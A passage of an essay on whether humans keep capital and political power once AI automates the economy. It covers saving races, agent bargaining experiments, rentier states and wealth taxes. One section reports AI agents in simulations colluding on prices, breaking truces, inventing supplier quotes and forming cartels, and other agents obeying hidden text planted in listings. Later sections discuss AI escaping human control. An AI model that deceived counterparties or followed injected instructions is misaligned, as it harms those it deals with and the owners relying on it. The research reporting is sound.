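The second group could also be family trusts that forbid heirs to touch the capital, or charitable foundations that spend very little, since both would grow in the same way. American foundations generally have to pay out 5% of their assets a year, but Trammell and Patel point out that this would hardly slow them if returns were many times higher. Heirs have often spent their families' fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect owners to guard against this with stricter trusts, because an heir who spent the family's capital could probably never earn it back without wages.

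### Would AIs end up with the capital?

Zvi finds it odd that Trammell and Patel name charitable trusts as likely winners but leave out AIs. He argues that the best returns would go to AIs instructed to seek them, so if AIs could own capital, they would end up controlling all of it. An AI with that goal would fit most of Trammell and Patel's description of the eventual winners, because it could reinvest almost everything, take exactly the risks that make wealth grow fastest, and stick to its plan for centuries. It would not start out rich, but in the example above a 99-to-1 disadvantage lasts less than two centuries.

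As long as the law prevents AIs from owning anything, the same process would favor the humans who own the best AIs and the funds that use them. Most people would still lose their share, but to other people.

An owner might try to avoid this by buying a share of every asset. A fund that owned 1% of everything and reinvested all its income would keep its 1% no matter how clever other investors were. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit doubts that humans could maintain such a fund. He cites *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which disputes the hope that humans could live off their capital in an AI economy. As Kulveit summarizes it, rapid change keeps creating new kinds of capital, and investors who know less than the AIs cannot buy into all of them in time. He expects the human share to fall to roughly zero.

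Even slow dilution would greatly shrink the fund's share. If 2% of all capital each year were new assets that the fund had no part in, its share would halve in 34 years and fall to 13% of its original level after a century. This objection is strongest if AIs start most of the new companies and finance them privately. It is weaker if public companies go on creating most new capital, because the fund's stock in them would then rise in value too.

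The usual reply is that a small share could still be a lot of money. In the 166th year of the example with 13% returns, humans own only 1% of all wealth, but the couple's $307,400 has become about $23 billion for their heirs. That money would buy less if richer buyers outbid the heirs for land and energy, and it would be safe only if the owners of the other 99% left them alone. Zvi cheerfully accepted such a bargain, and one of his readers joked that these were the words of a man whose galactic neighbors were about to kill him.

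### A race to save

If people believed that their wealth on the day of automation would settle their place for good, they would have a reason to save as much as possible beforehand. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models this race. All households start with equal wealth, and each year there is some chance that AI takes over all work. The wages that people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labor is proportional to

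(k / K)^λ

k is the household's capital on that day, K is the average, and λ measures how much a household's wealth affects what it gets. If λ is 0, every household gets the same. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more, and if λ is 2, it gets 21% more.

With λ at 1, the one-year interest rate starts at about 10% or 16%, depending on which of two forecasts of AI's arrival households believe, compared with about 3% without the race. Interest rates rise because anyone who lends money gives up the chance to hold capital, which now brings a claim on future AI labor as well as an ordinary return. Households also save about 80% of output at first. Maresca calls this extreme and expects real people to respond less strongly.

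Each household in the model saves to get ahead of the others, but because they all do it, their shares stay equal and they consume less. The result would probably be different if households started out unequal. A family with the median income of $82,200 that saved 80% of it would have to live on about $16,000, while a family with an income of $10 million could save the same proportion without hardship. The model cannot show how much this would widen the wealth gap, because all its households are identical.

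### Advisers that owners cannot judge

Trammell and Patel do not expect investing talent to matter in the long run, because anyone with the same budget could buy the same AI advice. But the owner would still have to trust that advice. A driver who knows nothing about cars cannot tell, even afterwards, whether she needed the new gearbox a mechanic sold her. Similarly, an owner who could not follow an AI economy would not know whether her adviser had paid too much for an asset or taken a commission from the seller.

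Fast growth would make this harder to notice. If human owners in the example above lost an extra 1% of their wealth each year to hidden losses, their statements would still show savings growing by 6% a year, but the AIs would catch up after 124 years instead of 166.

This could happen even with an honest adviser if it is less able than the AI on the other side of the deal, a possibility that several recent experiments have tested. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart already has software agents negotiating small contracts with thousands of suppliers. In the paper's own simulations of supply contracts, AI agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible joint gain. Those figures suggest that agents are good at finding deals that benefit both sides, but even if a pair of agents captured the whole gain, one side could still get almost none of it.

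### Stronger agents against weaker ones

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested who gets the gain by having nine AI models bargain with one another over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. The agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

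The researchers then compared 39 deals that several pairs of models had all completed. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and used deals between two copies of it as the baseline.

| Weaker model | Price it paid to a strong seller | Price it got from a strong buyer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% more | 14% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% more | 8% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% more | 7% less |

Owners with weaker agents lost money both as buyers and as sellers, but they lost much more as sellers. Sellers' profits must have fallen by a larger percentage than their prices did, because their costs stayed the same. However, average payments were about $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties probably account for most of the result.

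Even a 2% disadvantage would matter to someone who traded often. If human owners replaced all their investments once a year and lost 2% each time, the AIs in the first example would catch up after 96 years instead of 166. The disadvantage would hardly affect an owner who bought once and held for decades.

Some weaker agents also broke their instructions. As buyers, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%, compared with 3% or less for the stronger models. Some agents told the seller how much they could spend, then paid more than the retail price. Agents with large budgets generally bargained less hard, and their discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller than those of agents with small budgets. A rich owner might therefore do better not to tell her agent how wealthy she is. No real buyers or sellers took part, so Zhu and colleagues could not test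 whether people who lost money would have noticed.

These models are now old, and newer ones make fewer elementary mistakes. But the losing side loses because its agent is weaker than the other side's, and progress does not necessarily narrow that gap. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that exploitative patterns persisted between more advanced models in simple bargaining games.

### Too many offers

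An agent can also lose money by choosing badly among sellers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular dishes from a restaurant, or particular jobs from a contractor, along with features such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent had to find the cheapest business that offered everything. A customer's gain was the value of the order minus its price, and an order missing anything the customer requested was worth nothing.

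When the search tool showed agents only the three best matches, the best models got customers close to the highest possible gain. But when an ordinary search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

A likely reason is that the agents tended to accept the first offer. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though in the mildest case it was 4.5-fold. In such a market, a seller would gain more by replying quickly than by charging less. Investors whose agents behaved like this would overpay whenever the fastest seller was not the cheapest.

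Some agents were also easy to mislead. In some tests, certain businesses had invented awards or reviews, or descriptions with hidden text telling agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, the hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

All these losses came from mistakes by agents that were trying to serve their customers, so the losses are not evidence of what advisers with their own aims would do. The market was also static, so agents could not learn from a bad purchase or avoid a seller who had cheated them before, both of which real investors rely on.

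### Agents told to make money

In another set of simulations, the agents worked for their own profit. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which an AI model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It buys stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Each model starts with $500, and its score is its average final balance over five runs. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000. By July, Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182.

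Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, called the Arena, where several models sell from the same place and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals in July and soon priced below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 made up quotes from other suppliers to get better prices. It broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Over six Arena runs, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds.

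Breaking more truces did not lead to a win. Some reports say Opus 5 won the contest with $11,182, but the Japanese site TechFeed gives that figure as Opus 5's average when it played alone. In the July Arena round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

Andon Labs has seen similar behavior in other models. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* says that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. If honest agents usually earned less, owners who chose their advisers by results would end up with dishonest ones. But one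 model's lower earnings are weak evidence that honest agents usually earn less, especially since the July winner broke far fewer truces than the runner-up.

The models deceived suppliers and rivals to enrich the business they ran, but did not cheat its owner. Human owners would be in danger mostly when such an agent worked for a business they traded or competed with. The test also cannot show whether a human supplier would have believed the invented quotes, because the suppliers were simulated. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, the models may have acted this way because they knew they were in a simulation, where nothing was at stake.

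### Did the losers notice?

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* experiment (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Each person had $100 to spend and told an AI interviewer what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then traded on their own, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The company secretly ran the same market four times, and only one version counted. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. They sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle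 for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

These gaps of 12% to 13% are unlikely to be due to chance. If the choice of model made no difference, gaps this large would appear about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% for buyers. Anthropic warns that they may overstate the effect of the model, because Opus agents might have found better opportunities.

The people with weaker agents do not seem to have noticed. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants gave an average of 4.05 to deals by Opus agents and 4.06 to deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one, a split that could easily arise by chance. Participants may have cared more about which goods they got than about a few dollars. With so few people, the survey could also have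 missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference either. People who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less, and after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices, they did not sell for significantly more. An owner with a weak agent could not have made up for it with better instructions.

The participants were colleagues trading things they no longer needed, and their agents had no reason to exploit anyone. Someone who sold a house for 13% too little might look into it more carefully than someone who lost $2.68 on a plush toy, but she would need to know what price a better agent would have got. Investors today can compare their returns with a stock market index and soon see if an adviser is doing worse than the market. This check would fail if the fastest-growing capital never entered the index.

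## Would governments go on enforcing human ownership?

Patience and honest advice help an owner only while someone enforces her claims. Today governments do this through courts, police and land registries, funded mostly by taxes on what people earn and spend. In an automated economy, owners without wages would rely heavily on that protection, but the government might need little from them in return. It could then neglect to protect its citizens' property. Or, if citizens kept control of the government, the many who owned little could vote to redistribute what the rest had.

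### What governments need from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people might gradually lose control of the economy, culture and government as AI systems replace them, without any AI plotting to seize power. It argues that governments look after citizens partly because citizens vote, but perhaps even more because governments need them to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and cooperate.

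Automation could make taxes on work matter much less to a government. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which wages make up 60, about the same share as in US national income. If the government takes 30% of all income, it collects 18 from workers and 12 from owners. A general strike would cost it far more than 18, because most machines stop when nobody runs them. Now suppose automation raises output to 1,000 and total wages fall to 10. The government collects 300, of which workers pay 3, and a general strike would cost it 1% of its revenue.

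Governments also need people to use force for them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an army that dislikes the government can let it fall. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this limit on governments, because automated forces could do the same work and AI surveillance could detect a protest before it grew.

They add that the legal system could become too complicated for people to use if AIs drafted the laws and decided the cases. A couple whose pension fund stopped paying might then need an AI to tell them whether they had a claim. Governments would have strong reasons to allow this, since AI officials would cost less than human ones and a country that refused to use them could fall behind its rivals.

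In his essay "Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition", Rudolf Laine reaches a similar conclusion by asking why governments have treated people better over the past few centuries. He points to changes in moral beliefs, greater wealth, and competition between states, which favored states with educated and fairly free workers. AI would add wealth and have an uncertain effect on morals, but it would end the need for workers. The essay became a chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series that Laine wrote with Luke Drago. The title refers to what happens when governments and companies earn their money from AI and so stop investing in people.

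Laine thinks money would become more powerful than ever, because anyone with enough of it could buy as much AI talent as they wanted, while today even billionaires struggle to hire the best people. But Kulveit and colleagues think much of that power could pass from human owners to AIs.

Human owners would also still pay nearly all the tax in the example above, but this may give them little hold over the government, because the machines would produce just as much if the government owned them. Owners who cannot withhold their machines have no equivalent of a strike, unless they can move their capital to another country.

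### What happens in oil states

Some governments, known as rentier states, already get their revenue largely from sources other than their citizens' work, usually oil. *The Intelligence Curse* treats them as a preview of an AI economy and gives the Democratic Republic of Congo as a warning. The country has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Congo is a poor test case, because untapped minerals don't fund a government and the country has also suffered decades of war.

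Countries that earn a great deal from natural resources vary enormously in how well their economies do. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, reports that they grew more slowly than other countries on average over four decades, but he finds the variation more interesting than the average. He contrasts Nigeria and Venezuela, which did badly, with Norway and Botswana, which did well. Researchers also disagree about whether resource wealth harms democracy. Most published studies find that it does, but some credible ones find no effect or a benefit.

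Norway is the usual hopeful example. Listhaug (2005), in *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, describes how the state brought oil wealth under political control by taking a large part in production and taxing it heavily. The state puts its oil income into a fund now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The Economist (2026) reports that the treasury took ten times as much cash from the fund in 2025 as in 2008, though this was a smaller share of the fund's value. If returns stayed above 6% a year after inflation, the government might be able to cut taxes and keep raising spending long after the oil ran out. The Economist calls this thinking complacent, and the fund has earned only about 4% a year since 1998.

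Norway still depends on its people, though. Oil and gas bring in roughly a fifth of national income in a typical recent year, and most adults have jobs and pay tax. Its example shows that a democracy can handle a windfall well, but is little guide to how a government would act if it didn't need its citizens' work at all.

The Gulf monarchies are a closer parallel. Citizens make up little more than a tenth of Qatar's population, and foreigners do nearly all the work in private companies. Yet the citizens pay no income tax and receive free schooling and health care, while the foreign workers have few rights and no vote. If governments served only the people whose labor they needed, Qatar's would favor the foreign workers over the citizens.

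But Qatar's rulers do need their citizens for other things. Citizens run the ministries, and many belong to families with long ties to the rulers. Fear can also make a ruler generous. Oman began spending its oil money on schools and clinics in the 1970s, while it was fighting a rebellion in the south. A government with an automated army would have less to fear from a rebellion, so this reason for generosity might disappear along with the need for labor.

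The form of government a country has when the money arrives also seems to matter. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969. Ruling families governed the Gulf monarchies before oil and still do. On this evidence, a democracy that automated its economy might well stay one. Kenworthy, in *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy*, adds that democracy has hardly ever been overturned in countries with a national income above $10,000 per person. Venezuela is less reassuring. It became a democracy in 1958, when its oil industry was already running, and later lost most of its political freedom. These comparisons may also be a limited guide, because every country in them still needed human police officers.

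### Would people lose their hold over the state?

Trammell and Patel propose to limit inequality with a worldwide tax on capital, which assumes that voters could still make governments collect it. Kulveit, who expects humans to end up with almost none of the capital, doubts this. In Zvi's paraphrase, he replies that humans would also lose their share of useful capacity for violence, so their threats would have no effect and they would lose control of the state too. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit complains more broadly that economists writing about advanced AI often change a few numbers and assume that society's basic structure stays the same.

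The first step of this argument could take a long time. If humans lost their share of capital only by saving less than AIs, they might still own most capital after a century. The second step depends on whom the automated forces obey. A president can command an army without being stronger than anyone else, because the soldiers accept her orders as lawful. If AI soldiers accepted an elected government's orders in the same way, voters would not need force of their own. Kulveit's conclusion follows if the AI soldiers stop obeying, or if they obey a small group that ignores voters.

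*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) calls the pessimistic view perhaps "too fatalistic". Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labor is not highly valued, including disabled and elderly people. Such payments can last because rich taxpayers in effect police one another. If one cheats on his taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts that make him pay, and each knows the same would happen to her. But Trammell and Ho accept that people might want a stronger guarantee than an arrangement among the wealthy.

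People might also act before they lost their influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow loss gives people time to understand the problem and use AI to help fix it, and that if everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to respond. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies profiting from automation would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which would make a response harder to organize. Strong economic growth could also hide the loss of influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that these scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption is questionable, since millions of people who had lost their wages might elect a government that stopped AI progress.

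If people did lose all their influence, Zvi thinks any support for those without capital would be charity. That charity could be cheap, since in an economy a thousand times larger than today's, $100,000 a year for each of eight billion people would take about 0.7% of world output. This doesn't mean anyone would choose to pay it, and a government that did could still take everything its citizens owned.

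### Voters who own little

If voters keep their power, large owners face a different danger, which is that voters could redistribute their wealth. Suppose the United States put a one-time 5% tax on all household wealth and shared the money equally among households. Average household wealth is $1.24 million, so each household would receive $62,000. The couple with $307,400 would pay $15,370 and come out $46,630 ahead. A large majority of households would gain, at least before anyone moved or hid their money. Zvi expects massive redistribution if wealth becomes extremely concentrated and voters remain in control.

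But voters do not always take such offers. *Equal Treatment and the Inelasticity of Tax Policy to Rising Inequality* investigates why democracies sometimes fail to respond to rising inequality with higher taxes on the rich. In November 2026, California voted on such an offer, Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. Most of the money would have gone to health care.

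California voters rejected the Prop. 40 billionaire tax by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Wealthy opponents gave $378.4 million to defeat it, including $102 million from the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, while the campaign in favor raised $33.5 million. The union behind the tax expected it to raise $100 billion. Even if it had raised only $30 billion, the opponents would have spent about 1.3% of that amount.

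Campaign money was probably not the only reason voters rejected the tax. Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's largest teachers' union opposed it, although the state Democratic Party supported it. In a poll just before the election, 45% of voters wanted to tax billionaires more to fund public services, while 35% cared more about keeping them in the state. The economist John Matsusaka told Jefferson Public Radio that campaign money doesn't change people's core values but can exploit their uncertainty. Hindustan Times' *California Voters Reject Unprecedented Tax on Billionaires* reports that support fell as advertisements presented the tax as a threat to ordinary Californians.

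Opponents also warned that billionaires would leave, and some had already gone. CBS News cites a Stanford study which found that departing billionaires had removed about $540 billion, or 30% of California's billionaire wealth, from the tax base. It estimated that the tax might raise only $30 billion. A 5% tax on the remaining 70% would raise about $63 billion, so the study must have also allowed for other losses. The Nobel Prize-winning economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz supported the tax and said that venture funding in California had risen since the union proposed it.

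Californians also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property. State lawmakers cannot override the ban, though voters could repeal it, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. The union plans to try again in 2028.

Taxes on high incomes did much better that year. Voters in Washington kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and voters in Colorado approved an 8.4% rate on income above the same level. Legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island passed new taxes on million-dollar incomes. For an investor earning 10% a year, a 9.9% income tax takes about 1% of her wealth annually, so in five years it would take about as much as Proposition 40. But income taxes usually don't apply to gains on shares that an owner never sells, and the largest fortunes consist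 mostly of such shares.

### Who would hold the capital?

A tax on capital can change who owns it. If a government collected 2% of all shares every year and kept them in a public fund, the fund would own half of all shares after about 35 years, provided it reinvested its income at the same rate as private owners. A 40% inheritance tax, paid once every 30 years, is equivalent to an annual tax of about 1.7%. Trammell and Patel favor large inheritance taxes, but Zvi objects that people might no longer die, in which case there would be no inheritances to tax. If only one country taxed capital, owners might move it abroad, which is why Trammell and Patel want the tax to be global.

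Trammell and Ho compare what governments might do with the money they raise, but not how they would raise it. They rank the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens over capital, from charity, which gives the least, to machines that citizens can switch off, which give the most. Who could later take the assets away depends largely on who holds them.

| Proposal | Who holds the capital | How citizens could lose the benefit |
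|---|---|---|
| Charity from the rich | Private owners | The owners stop giving |
| Universal basic income (cash for everyone) | Private owners, whom the government taxes | The government cuts the payments or can no longer collect the tax |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The government | The government spends the fund or keeps the income |
| Universal basic capital (shares for everyone) | Each citizen | Citizens sell their shares, or courts stop enforcing them |
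| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Each citizen | Someone seizes the machines or disables the switches |

Universal basic services, such as free housing and food, would leave citizens about as dependent on the government as a basic income would. A fund that owns company shares would protect them somewhat more, because a shareholder receives dividends wherever a company moves. A Californian fund that owned part of Google would have kept its shares when Brin left the state.

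A fund's weakness is that the government can cut its payments, as happened in Alaska. The state has invested part of its oil income since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and the state's highest court later upheld the cut. Residents could still vote, but they did not own shares in the fund themselves.

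Giving people shares directly would make such a cut harder, but people might sell the shares. Russia gave every citizen a privatization voucher in 1992, and many sold theirs for very little or put them into investment funds that collapsed. A few businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. Trammell and Ho note that a government could restrict sales, just as American law forbids people to borrow against their Social Security. Such a rule would protect people from their own mistakes, but it would also leave another part of their property under the government's control.

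A kill switch would let an owner shut down or even destroy the equipment assigned to her. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous if done badly, but they include it because it would give owners something like a strike. The threat would work only if many people acted together and the government could not quickly replace the machines. Of these proposals, only the kill switch would give citizens any leverage if the courts failed. As Patel points out in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, shares and government payments both depend on today's system of laws and property rights surviving.

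### Would abundance change the law?

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson doubts that today's property law would survive. He thinks it more realistic that AI this capable would escape human control. If people did keep control and everyone had plenty, he would expect their understanding of property to change considerably. He also asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if they met everyone's material needs.

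New technology has changed property law before. For centuries, English and American lawyers held that a landowner also owned all the air above the land. In 1946 the US Supreme Court rejected this idea because it would have made every flight across the country a trespass. The court still let a chicken farmer claim compensation for military planes that flew just above his barn. Landowners lost a claim that few had ever used but kept the rights that affected their daily lives. A similar change might leave the couple their house while ending someone else's claim to an asteroid or an entire industry. It would probably be harder to make such a change for land and energy, which would still be scarce.

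Alternatively, the richest owners might use AI to prevent any such change. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI could make the world more stable and give people more control over the wealth they leave behind, so the wars and reckless heirs that used to break up fortunes might disappear. Laine cites *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes all large reductions in inequality to mass war, revolution, state collapse or plague. Most of East Asia's land reforms also came soon after a war. An AI police force that could prevent revolutions would remove one of the main ways fortunes have ended.

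Small owners could not count on the same security. *On owning galaxies* describes a scenario in which the head of an AI company uses its systems to take control of everything. He might have to give some people a stake to win their support, but far fewer people than own property today. Someone who no longer needed the courts to protect his own fortune would have little reason to maintain them to protect other people's pension funds. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, regards competition policy as a critical safeguard, along with changes to political institutions.

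Large owners today still have a reason to care whether everyone else has a stake in the system. One of Zvi's readers argues that people without one stop defending the system, so extreme inequality destroys the social agreement that makes property enforceable. On this view, a moderate tax could make owners' remaining property safer. But the argument depends on poorer people being able to threaten the system, and an owner with a loyal automated army might decide she could safely ignore them.
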